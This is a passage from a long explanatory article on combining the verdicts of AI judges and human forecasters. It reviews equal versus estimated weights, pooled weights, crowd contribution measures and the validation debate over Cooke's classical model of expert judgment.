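A user can catch this in two ways. The first is an out-of-sample test, which picks the judges on one set of questions and scores them on another. The supposed specialists would fall back to 80% on the second set. The second way is to compare the spread of the scores with what luck would produce. With 20 questions and 80% accuracy, luck alone gives a standard deviation of nine points. If the measured spread is no wider than that, the estimate of t is zero, and shrinkage gives all ten judges the same score.

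### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists met this problem long before AI judges existed. In 1969, Bates and Granger derived the weights that minimise the expected squared error of a combined forecast. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, the weight on forecast 1 is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and forecast 2 gets the rest. In practice, a simple average often beats these supposedly optimal weights. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, as Thompson, Qian and Vasnev recount in *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022). Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, had already concluded from a review of the literature that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

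The main explanation is that the weights are optimal only if the variances and correlations are known, and in practice they have to be estimated. Claeskens and colleagues' 2016 theory is that equal weights introduce a small bias but avoid the much larger variance from estimating weights. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* likewise attributes the success of simple methods to people's errors in estimating skill and correlation from short histories.

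Weighting two forecasters by their past accuracy may be only slightly better than weighting them equally. Suppose their errors are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1. The best weights are 0.55 and 0.45, which give a combined error variance of 0.548. Equal weights give 0.553, only 0.9% more. If the errors follow a normal distribution, estimated weights can be expected to do better than equal ones only after about 110 past forecasts from each forecaster. If the standard deviations were 1 and 2 instead, equal weights would give 56% more variance than the best weights, and a handful of past forecasts would be enough to justify using estimated weights.

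Correlated errors make the weights even harder to estimate. If two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.90, the formula gives the better forecaster a weight of 0.96. At a correlation of 0.95, the weights become 1.38 for the better forecaster and −0.38 for the other, so a small mistake about the correlation can change the combined forecast a lot. The number of quantities to estimate also grows quickly with the number of forecasters. With 34 forecasters, there are 595 variances and covariances.

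Another explanation is that conditions change, so the weights that would have been best in the past aren't the best later. There is still no accepted way to predict when a simple average will do better. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 50 years of research and concluded that forecasters still had little guidance.

The puzzle is a good reason to start with equal weights for a panel of similar AI judges, but a weaker one when the judges differ widely in ability, because equal weights then reduce accuracy much more.

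### When local, global and partly pooled weights win

Thompson and colleagues directly tested whether a forecaster's weight should depend on what they are forecasting. They used a quarterly survey in which the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters about growth, inflation and unemployment in the eurozone. The survey asks for forecasts of each one and two years ahead, which gives six types of question. The researchers kept the 34 forecasters who had made at least 40 forecasts of every type, which left at most 90 quarters of data.

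They compared separate weights for each type, a single set of weights for all types, and partly pooled weights. The partly pooled method minimises the sum, over all types, of

estimated error variance + λ × (sum of squared weights) + γ × (squared distance from the average weights).

A larger λ pulls the weights towards equality, and a larger γ pulls each type's weights towards the average for all types. Setting γ to zero gives local weights, and letting it grow without limit gives one global set. The researchers chose γ by cross-validation, leaving out one past observation at a time and checking how well weights fitted to the rest predicted it.

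In simulations with 50 forecasters, global weights beat local ones when skill at one type of question strongly predicted skill at others, but could do worse when it didn't. With 25 past observations and two or five types, global weights did about as well as local ones even when skill at one type didn't predict skill at another. With 150 observations, global weights did worse even when the correlation between forecasters' skill on different types was two-thirds. The partly pooled weights came close to the better method in most conditions, and often beat both when the correlation was moderate.

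The table shows the results on the real forecasts when the six types shared information. Each figure is the average squared error divided by that of equal weights, so figures below 1 are better than a simple average. "Tuned" means that cross-validation chose λ as well as γ.

| | Local | Global | Partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, fixed λ | 1.059 | 0.894 | 0.856 |
| 2017–2019, tuned λ | 0.843 | 0.877 | 0.800 |
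| 2020–2021, fixed λ | 1.046 | 1.007 | 0.995 |
| 2020–2021, tuned λ | 0.968 | 0.997 | 0.973 |

Much of the improvement came from pulling the weights towards equality. In 2017–2019, local weights did slightly worse than a simple average before λ was tuned and clearly better afterwards. Pooling across types reduced the error further, from 0.843 to 0.800. But the test periods contain only 12 and 8 quarters, so differences of a few percent could easily be chance.

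The results also differ widely between types, which the averages don't show. With λ fixed, partly pooled weights cut the squared error of one-year unemployment forecasts by 64% compared with equal weights, but raised the error of two-year inflation forecasts by 72%. In hindsight, the best choice was almost no pooling for unemployment and the maximum for inflation. Cross-validation sometimes failed to find the right amount. For two-year unemployment forecasts, it chose enough pooling to raise the relative error from 0.27 to 0.45.

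From 2020, the pandemic disrupted the economy, and most of the advantage over equal weights disappeared. Thompson and colleagues suggested that equal weights were probably suitable until more data became available. A major change to an AI judge or to the questions it marks could make its old record misleading in the same way.

Equal weights did much worse in another of their tests, which combined nine statistical models on 116 economic and financial series. A few of the models were bad, and methods that learned from past errors gave them little or no weight. Global and partly pooled weights performed almost identically, probably because the same models did badly on most of the series.

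*Combining Forecasts from Multiple Experts for Multiple Variables* also supports pooling. Its method uses an expert's forecasts of other variables to separate the expert's general tendency to err from errors specific to one variable. In some forecasting environments, but not all, it beat widely used methods that treat each variable separately.

Local weights make most sense when the records are long and skill on one type of question is a poor predictor of skill on another. Global weights suit short records and closely related types. Partial pooling is the safest choice when users don't know how related the types are, provided they check it against equal weights on questions they didn't use to set the weights.

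### Weighting AI judges on a small budget

Research on AI judges shows that weights can pay off early when the judges are very unequal. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, ranked AI models from judges' comparisons of their answers. Each judge has one reliability parameter, γ (unrelated to the pooling parameter above), and the probability that the judge prefers model i to model j is

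1/(1 + exp(−γ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' quality scores. The highest γ in one panel of eight judges was 3.51 and the lowest was 0.046. For two models one point apart in quality, the judge with the highest γ would prefer the better model 97% of the time, and the judge with the lowest would do so 51% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then reduced the number of judges and comparisons. The weighted method matched or beat equal weighting throughout, with the largest gains when comparisons or judges were few. This test compared each method's ranking with the one it produced from the full data, so it shows that the weighted ranking stabilizes with less data but doesn't show that it is correct. A better check compared the rankings with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the human one,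 compared with 0.970 for equal weights.

These gains are consistent with the forecast combination puzzle because the method estimates only one number per judge and ignores correlations, and some of the judges were close to useless. Estimating a separate reliability for each judge on each type of question would take more data. Xu and colleagues list the lack of such local weights as a limitation.

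Li compared weighting a whole panel of judges with keeping only its best members, using half of JudgeBench's 350 items to set the weights and the other half for testing. With equal weights, the 38 judges were right on 70.4% of the test items. Weighting all of them by their records on the first half raised this to 73.9%, and weighting only the best three raised it to 80.3%. Lucky records cannot explain the improvement, because Li tested the judges on new items.

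Li still recommends keeping the whole panel, because it produced better probabilities after further calibration with as few as 20 labels. This result is doubtful. The calibrated panel's reported log loss on JudgeBench was 0.016. Each wrong prediction adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total before averaging, so the panel must have been right on at least 97.7% of items. It was right on 73.9% before calibration, and adjusting its probabilities should not normally improve accuracy that much. It could if the data nearly always listed the correct answer in the same position, since the calibration step could then predict the answer from its position instead of the judges' verdicts.

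Budgets also limit how often users can query each judge. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of queries among answers when a judge scores the same answer differently on different runs. The aim is to minimise the largest error in any answer's estimated score, so answers whose scores vary more should get more queries.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several judges with different prices. They show that each answer needs only one judge, the one with the lowest product of cost and variance on that answer. Suppose one judge costs one cent per query and has a variance of 0.5, while another costs ten cents and has a variance of 0.1. Ten queries to the cheaper judge cost the same as one query to the other, but their average has a variance of 0.05. Total squared error across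 answers is lowest when the user spends on each answer in proportion to the square root of the product of its judge's cost and variance. At the same cost per query, an answer with four times the variance therefore gets twice the money.

Since users don't know the variances, Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot in which every judge scores every answer at least twice. For 1,000 answers and ten judges, that takes at least 20,000 queries before the main phase. The method adds a safety margin to each estimated variance so that a judge whose few pilot scores happen to agree doesn't look perfectly consistent. In tests on simulated data and on scores from three real judges, the method produced smaller errors than dividing queries equally.

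The method assumes that every judge's scores are right on average. A judge that gives the same wrong score every time has no variance, so the method would favour it. Lee and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem in the real scores, where the error stopped falling as the budget grew.

More queries cannot reveal such a bias, so users still need some human labels, but they can get by with fewer if they choose carefully which items to label. *Metric Match* (2026) uses AI-generated labels to pick a representative subset for people to label. Compared with random selection, it reduced the error in estimates of judge reliability by an average of 18.7%, and reached a given level of error with 32.5% fewer human labels. Reliability here means how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores, so these figures may not apply to estimates of accuracy.

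## Do people who forecast well in one field forecast well in others?

People who forecast accurately in one field tend to do better than average in others, but their results in the field at hand are usually a better guide. Some of the best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people predict the same events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

### Records from the same field and from another

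Three experiments published in 2024 compared ways of combining people's answers to problems from art, science and sport and to a test of emotional intelligence. The researchers weighted the answers by people's past results in the same domain, by their past results in a different domain, or without using past results. Same-domain weights generally gave the most accurate combined answers, but weights from another domain sometimes worked as well.

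A record from another field can compete if it is long and the two skills are closely related. The shrinkage formula shows how long and how closely. A record of n questions has reliability

R = n/(n + k),

where k is again the break-even point, now between a person's record and the average of all forecasters. The correlation between a person's record and their true skill in that field is √R. If true skill in two fields has a correlation of ρ, a record from the other field, with reliability R′, predicts skill in the field at hand with a correlation of ρ√R′. It is therefore the better guide when

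ρ²R′ > R.

Suppose k is 16 in both fields, and a user has each person's results on 10 questions about sport and 100 about science. The sport record has a correlation of 0.62 with skill at sport questions. The science record's correlation with that skill is 0.74 if ρ is 0.8, but only 0.46 if ρ is 0.5. The two records predict it equally well when ρ is about 0.67. If both records had 100 questions, the sport record would predict it better at any ρ below 1.

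In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, political experts who forecast well in their specialties were somewhat more likely to forecast well outside them. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists the correlations as 0.39 for calibration (how well stated probabilities match how often events happen) and 0.31 for discrimination (how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't).

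Luck lowers such correlations, because an observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both calibration records had a reliability of 0.5, the observed 0.39 would imply a true correlation of 0.78. If both had a reliability of 0.8, it would imply 0.49. With either true correlation, some experts could still be much better in one field than in another.

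Experts' ratings of how relevant their expertise was were little help in finding those fields, with a correlation of only 0.09 with better calibration. In tournaments on social trends, social scientists were no better than other people overall, but those with expertise in the specific area were more accurate, according to Scimex's *Experts appear no better at predicting future social trends than the rest of us*. A literature review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found it unclear whether good general forecasters outperform specialists.

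### How stable forecasting skill is

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people who forecast world events for two years in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The tournament had 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome, and adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

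Forecasters' early results predicted their later ones. After the first 25 questions closed, when people had attempted 15 on average, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' adjusted scores differed by an average of 0.54, a large gap given that the standard deviation of all the forecasters' overall averages was 0.29.

Skill was also fairly general within world politics. Mellers and colleagues grouped questions by region, answer format and how long they stayed open. People who were accurate on one group of questions tended to be accurate on the others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the variation in accuracy. This makes it less useful to keep a separate record of each forecaster's accuracy for each region.

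However, some of this stability may have come from the forecasters' circumstances. The researchers randomly assigned some people to training in probability and some to teams that shared information. Both treatments improved accuracy, and many people kept the same treatment in the second year, so a person's good record might have been partly due to a good team.

Three results allow a rough estimate of k, and so of how many resolved questions it takes to identify a good forecaster. Rearranging the formula above gives k = n(1 − R)/R. The first two results use the correlation between people's scores on two sets of questions. The third uses Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how consistent people's scores are across questions. The record lengths are averages, and people answered very different numbers of questions.

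| Forecasters | Reliability | Questions per record | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 people in IARPA's first tournament, random halves | 0.75 | 21.5 | 7 |
| 547 paid workers in a later IARPA tournament, earlier and later halves | 0.54 | about 27 | 23 |
| 743 people in the study by Mellers and colleagues | 0.88 | 121 | 17 |

On these figures, a record of 20 questions should get between 47% and 74% of the weight, and the average forecaster should get the rest.

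Records also become less predictive with time. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that people's leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons of IARPA's first tournament had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44, although a season generally had more than 100 questions. For ranks in prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. The correlation of 0.75 between random halves of a record probably overstates how well a record predicts results a year later, because the halves mix questions from the same months.

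In the later tournament, by the time 20 questions had resolved, information about people's past activity and accuracy was more useful than intelligence and knowledge tests. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their future accuracy better than their past accuracy did. People who update their forecasts often tend to be more accurate, and this habit can be observed before any outcome is known. Weighting people by estimated skill improved the combined forecasts, but sophisticated estimates added little to simple ones.

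A short test can partly replace a long track record. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events (a correlation of 0.87). The test measures abilities such as using base rates (how often similar events happen) and includes some real forecasting questions. The top 20% of test-takers were about as accurate as "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. But an organiser who admitted only the top quarter of scorers would have rejected a third of the superforecasters.

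### Weighting people by what they add to the crowd

An accurate forecaster who always agrees with everyone else adds nothing to the group's average forecast. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) therefore weights people by how much the crowd's accuracy falls without them.

Their contribution-weighted model first averages everyone's probabilities for an event and scores the average as

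S = 100 − 50 × Σ(o − m)².

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, m is the crowd's average probability for an outcome, and o is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no event scores 75. The model then removes one person, recalculates the crowd's score and records the difference. A person's contribution is the average of these differences over all the events they forecast. For the next event, the model drops everyone without a positive contribution and weights the others in proportion to their contributions.

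*Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, an earlier draft of the paper by Budescu and Chen, gives an example in which nine people each put the probability of an event at 20%, and the event happens. Their average forecast scores 36. A tenth person says 70%, which raises the average to 25% and the score to 43.75, so that person's contribution is 7.75. The contribution would have been zero if the tenth person had also said 20%, or if all ten had said 95%, even though each of them would then have scored 99.75.

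The measure therefore rewards people for being right when most of the crowd is wrong. The log-odds rule treats a judge who corrects the crowd the same as an equally accurate one who repeats its mistakes.

Budescu and Chen tested the model on a public forecasting website, where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 yes-or-no events. They calculated weights only for the 420 people who had answered at least 10 questions. To predict each event, they used weights calculated from the other events. The table shows how the combined forecasts scored.

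| Weighting method | Mean | Median | Worst event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 | 91.90 | 39.93 |
| Positive contributors, weighted equally | 86.46 | 89.55 | 39.52 |
| All 420, weighted equally | 83.73 | 87.45 | 41.58 |
| Best 220 by own accuracy, weighted by accuracy | 80.07 | 89.16 | 9.46 |
| All 420, weighted by own accuracy | 77.35 | 82.84 | 25.31 |

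Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score. About 60% of this gain came from choosing whom to include, and the rest came from weighting them differently. On average, the model kept 220 people, more than half of those eligible.

Weighting people by their own accuracy did worse than weighting them equally. The combined forecast of the best 220 people had a higher median score than the simple average but failed badly on a few events. On its worst event, it gave the actual outcome a probability of only about 5%, compared with about 24% for the simple average on its own worst event.

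This comparison may understate how well accuracy weights work in general. If the weights had been proportional to past scores, someone with a score of 90 would have had only 1.5 times the weight of someone with a score of 60. The result for all 420 people should then have been close to the simple average, so a fall of more than six points suggests that the weights were much more unequal. Shrinkage might have prevented some of the fall, since many of the records were short.

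Budescu and Chen also predicted 90 new events in order, updating the weights as each one resolved. The contribution model beat the simple average on 71 of them and raised the mean score from 83.56 to 87.90. That closes 26% of the gap to a perfect score, almost the same share as in the first test. The paper reports a 39% improvement, probably because it averages the percentage for each event.

When the researchers calculated contributions separately for each field, the results on new events varied widely.

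| Field | New events | Equal weights | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 15 | 85.41 | 92.46 |
| Politics | 49 | 84.26 | 91.13 |
| Policy | 25 | 81.74 | 84.35 |
| Business | 19 | 82.75 | 82.97 |
| Economy | 16 | 83.73 | 78.59 |

Contributions to military, policy and political forecasts were closely related to each other, which suggests a shared skill in world affairs. In economics, the weights made the forecasts worse. Only about ten people per economic event had positive contributions, and the original set had just 16 such events to learn from. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* offers a test of whether there are enough past judgments to trust a weighted average over a simple one. Budescu and Chen did not try weights from all fields together on each field's events, so their results don't show whether local or global contributions work better.

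A simulation in the same paper shows how using a single track record for everything can go wrong. It had 60 events and 90 forecasters, a third of whom used one clue, a third another and a third both. For the middle 20 events, only the first clue mattered. Forecasters who relied on it alone then made up 40% of the positive contributors, not much more than their one-third share of the crowd. Their contributions still included the first 20 events, when both clues had mattered, so the model was slow to identify them as specialists.

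Chen, Budescu and colleagues later found in *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (2016) that the model still performed well with fewer forecasters and less information about their past results.

### Two kinds of economic forecast

The European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which Thompson and colleagues also used, allows a closer comparison between two fields, inflation and economic growth. Budescu and Chen used its forecasts from 1999 to 2011. Each forecaster had assigned probabilities to ranges of possible values, and the model used earlier years to set the weights for the next.

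Contribution weights raised the average score for inflation forecasts from 57.86 to 60.97. For growth forecasts, they raised it from 53.39 to 54.48, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving each of the seven ranges the same probability would have scored 57.14, so even the weighted growth forecasts did worse than an uninformed guess.

Some people still had positive contributions to the growth forecasts, because contribution measures only whether a person improves the crowd's forecast. It can be positive even when the whole crowd forecasts poorly, which is why Budescu and Chen's comparison with the uninformed guess matters.

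Forecasters' contributions in one field only weakly predicted their contributions in the other. Of the forecasters, 27% contributed positively in both fields, 32% negatively in both, and 41% positively in only one. If contributions in the two fields had been unrelated, and similar shares of forecasters had contributed positively in each, about 50% would have done so in only one. Noise may partly explain why the relationship was weak, especially because the growth forecasts contained so little useful information.

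Even in inflation forecasting alone, the value of some people's forecasts changed over time. Among 76 forecasters with at least ten forecasts, 20 were consistently good, with positive contributions in 92% of periods. Another 15 scored below the uninformed guess on average but still had positive contributions in 63% of periods. Some of these 15 started badly and improved, while others started well and got worse. Budescu and Chen suggest that they relied on clues that were useful only at certain times.

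### When a few top forecasters lose to the crowd

For inflation, averaging the forecasts of the six people with the highest past contributions, weighted equally, gave the best score, 62.57. But Budescu and Chen identified six as the best number by trying many group sizes on the same forecasts. Groups of fewer than three people did worse than the simple average.

An analysis of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, found less benefit from small groups. An employee of the site took 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each and compared the whole crowd with the 5 to 30 people who had the best reputations before each question opened. These small groups almost always did worse on average than the crowd, and never clearly better.

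The top five forecasters did worse than the rest of the crowd. Top groups of 20 or more beat the rest, but only on questions with fewer than 200 participants. Past results were still informative, since the top groups did much better than random groups of the same size. Metaculus's algorithm, which weights everyone by past performance and pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, usually beat both the small groups and the unweighted crowd.

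A large crowd has an advantage because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose ordinary forecasters' errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the best forecasters' have one of 10. If these errors are independent, the average of five top forecasters is typically off by about 4.5 points, while the average of 200 ordinary ones is off by about 1.4. The five can be more accurate only if they also avoid mistakes that the rest of the crowd shares.

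The reputation score may have made the top groups look weaker than they could have been. It reflects participation as well as accuracy, and it covers all topics, so it might have missed specialists. The analysis also scored forecasts over the whole time a question was open. A small group's forecasts can become out of date, while someone in a large crowd is likely to respond to the latest news. These two problems limit what the Metaculus result implies about experts who all forecast at the same time, but they don't explain why the top six inflation forecasters did so well.

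### From forecasters to AI judges

Human forecasters usually choose which questions to answer, and this can hide differences in their skill between fields. On the website that Budescu and Chen studied, people answered an average of only 10 of the 104 questions. Mellers and colleagues' forecasters attempted 121 of 199. Someone who knows little about African politics can skip those questions, so their record will contain few of the mistakes they would have made. Adjusting for each question's difficulty does not supply the missing answers. Skill may therefore look more general than it would if everyone had to answer every question.

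Users can avoid this problem by having every AI judge mark the same questions. But forecasting questions eventually get answers, unlike many judging tasks. Mellers and colleagues' questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, after which the organisers could score every forecast. No later event shows whether a summary is fluent, so a user who wants a record on such questions has to pay people for labels. Calculating contributions requires those labels too.

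Dropping weak members also risks less accuracy in a panel of AI judges than in a crowd of hundreds, because the AI judges' errors overlap heavily. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent ones, so averaging more judges cancels relatively little error. This may help explain why Li's best three judges beat the full weighted panel of 38 on new JudgeBench items, while small groups on Metaculus usually lost to the crowd.

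The contribution method can work for AI judges if they give probabilities or scores. With a simple majority vote, removing one judge changes the verdict only when the vote is close, so most labelled items wouldn't help measure that judge's value. With averaged probabilities, removing a judge changes the result whenever that judge differs from the rest of the panel, so each such item helps somewhat.

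Human forecasters are a poor guide to how well AI judges' skill carries over from one field to another, because correlations between fields depend on how much the members of a group differ in overall ability. Tang and colleagues found correlations of 0.95 or more between subjects, but their 21 judges ranged from weak to very strong. Among five judges of nearly equal overall ability, the same variation in performance from subject to subject would change the ranking much more often.

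## Does weighting experts by test questions from their own field work?

Weighting experts by a short test in their own field usually beats weighting them equally, but by much less than the first comparisons suggested. Analysts often ask experts about quantities that nobody can measure in time for a decision, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, so they score the experts on other questions from the same field. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to study nuclear accidents and food poisoning, and during a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

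### How the classical model sets weights

Each expert answers about ten test questions, called seed or calibration questions. In one study, analysts asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. Nobody expects the experts to know the answer, so each gives three percentiles, which are the values that the true number has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true answer with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

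Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how analysts turn these percentiles into weights. The first step is to score statistical accuracy. For N test questions, the analyst finds the share sᵢ of true answers that fell in each interval and calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

D is zero if the shares match p exactly, and it grows as they differ more from p. The statistical accuracy score, C, is the probability that an expert with perfectly accurate percentiles would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

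The second score, informativeness, measures how far the expert's probabilities are from an even spread over the whole range of plausible values. For one question it is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the fraction of the range that interval i covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Narrow ranges usually score well whether or not they contain the true answer.

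An expert whose C is below a cut-off gets zero weight. Any other expert's weight is proportional to C × I, where I is averaged over the test questions. The table shows three invented experts who each answered ten questions. No cut-off has been applied.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Y | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 0.43 | 46% |
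| Z | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Only four of the ten true answers fell between Z's 5th and 95th percentiles, when nine should have. Z's very narrow ranges don't make up for this, because C varies far more between experts than I does.

The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined forecast has the highest C × I on the test questions. Here, a cut-off of 0.05 would remove Z, and one of 0.5 would leave only X. Cooke (2016) says in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that the cut-off also gives experts a reason to be honest, because in the long run they maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

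### Global weights and item weights

The weights in the table are global weights, so each expert has the same weight on every question in the study. Item weights keep the same C but replace the expert's average informativeness with their informativeness on the question at hand. Suppose X gives a narrow range on one question, with an I of 1.2, and Y gives a wide one, with an I of 0.4. With Z excluded, X would get 86% of the weight. If X had an I of 0.3 and Y had an I of 1.8 on the next question, X's share would fall to 26%.

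Global weights are specific to the experts' field, but not to types of question within it. A volcanologist who did well on test questions about gas and badly on those about ash would get the same weight on both. Item weights change from question to question, but the changes depend on the expert's confidence rather than their past results on similar questions. If the volcanologist were overconfident only about ash, item weights would give them more influence on ash questions, where they should have less.

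So neither scheme can detect a crossing within the field. When a study covers several disciplines, Hanea and Nane suggest a balanced set of test questions or, if resources allow, a separate panel for each discipline. Separate panels are closer to using local records, because each panel has its own test.

Item weights look slightly better than global weights on the questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that item weights scored higher in 14 of 33 studies, the same in 13 and lower in six. But its out-of-sample tests used only global weights, so they don't show whether item weights predict better. The same caution applies to AI panels that weight judges by their confidence on each item, which helps only if judges are more accurate when they are more confident.

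### The dispute over validation

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 studies that had used the classical model. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the test questions, but the weights were calculated from those same questions. Robert Clemen tested whether the advantage held on new questions by removing one test question at a time, recalculating the weights and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting won in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least nine about 21% of the time.

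Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated this kind of test on more of the data. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), they used 40 studies and no longer found a clear advantage, and they questioned whether test questions were worth the effort. Both ways of combining experts did significantly better than relying on the best expert alone.

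Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weights, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast probability of the missing tail falls to 32%. If the analyst removes a head instead, the second expert gets the larger weight, and the probability of the missing head falls to 32%. Over ten tosses, the probability that the method gives to the actual results is about 1% of what it would be with equal weights.

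But the coin example is extreme because it assumes equal numbers of heads and tails. With seven heads and three tails, the first expert stays far ahead whichever toss the analyst removes, and the same calculation lowers the probability of the results by only about 8%. The example shows that the bias can be severe, but not how large it was in the real studies.

Cooke also pointed out that removing a different question produces different weights. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 questions was left out. This makes Clemen's method less reliable, but it also shows how much a single question can change the weights in a real study.

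Later tests used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to measure the results. Cooke split the questions in each of 13 large studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani published an analysis of every possible split in 62 studies. According to Cooke's summary, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 45 of the 62, and its combined score was typically more than twice as high.

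### What the 33 newer studies showed

Colson and Cooke applied the same method to 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, which generally had better resources and documentation than the early ones. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study when both were scored on the same questions that set the weights, and its combined score was typically 3.36 times as high.

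Some of that advantage came from choosing the cut-off on the same questions. In Colson and Cooke's results, the weighted forecasts scored lower than equal weighting in one study with the cut-off and in six without it.

The out-of-sample advantage was much smaller. The table shows how it changed with the share of questions in the training set. The ratio is the combined score under performance weighting divided by the combined score under equal weighting, averaged over the 33 studies using the geometric mean.

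| Share of questions used to set weights | Studies won by performance weighting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 20 | 1.26 |
| 60% | 24 | 1.31 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 |
| All splits together | 23 | 1.32 |

If the methods were equally good, performance weighting would do better in 26 or more studies about 0.1% of the time, and in 23 or more about 1.8% of the time. The results varied widely between studies. With 80% of the questions in the training set, the ratio was 7.5 in a study of errors by flight crews but 0.44 in one on the effectiveness of surgery.

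Colson and Cooke prefer to use 80% of the test questions for training. With fewer training questions the weights are erratic, and they stabilize only when the training set contains about 70% of the questions. A larger training set also produces weights closer to those that the full study would use. But if a study has ten test questions, an 80% split leaves only two to check each forecast. Averaging over all 45 ways of choosing those two helps, but each check is still weak.

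Small test sets may also favour performance weighting, because they make overconfidence harder to detect. Suppose a method's 90% ranges contain the true answer only 60% of the time. On two questions, it would still capture both answers 36% of the time, compared with 81% for a calibrated method. Yet a narrow range gets its full informativeness score even on a single question. Some of the rise in the table might therefore come from weaker tests rather than better weights. In Eggstaff's data, however, performance weighting won a smaller share of studies as the training set grew larger than the test set.

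The advantage came from narrower ranges. At the 80% split, performance weighting had about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy of equal weighting but twice its informativeness. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision. Someone setting a sea wall's height might prefer a wide range that rarely misses the true value, while someone choosing between two similar projects could find that range too wide to be useful.

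### The analysis of 530 experts

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 studies, and its combined score was typically 1.63 times as high. If the results for the earlier 33 studies did not change, performance weighting did better in all 16 new studies.

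The average statistical accuracy score was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average about 0.5, so the performance-weighted forecasts were only slightly overconfident by this measure.

The gain was largest when one expert stood out. In studies where the method gave all the weight to the best expert, the typical ratio was 2.0, compared with 1.4 in the others. Lin and Cheng's results suggest that selecting a single expert can still be risky. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and his colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 training questions out of 16. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one case, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from zero to 100% depending on the questions chosen. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any particular set of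 weights.

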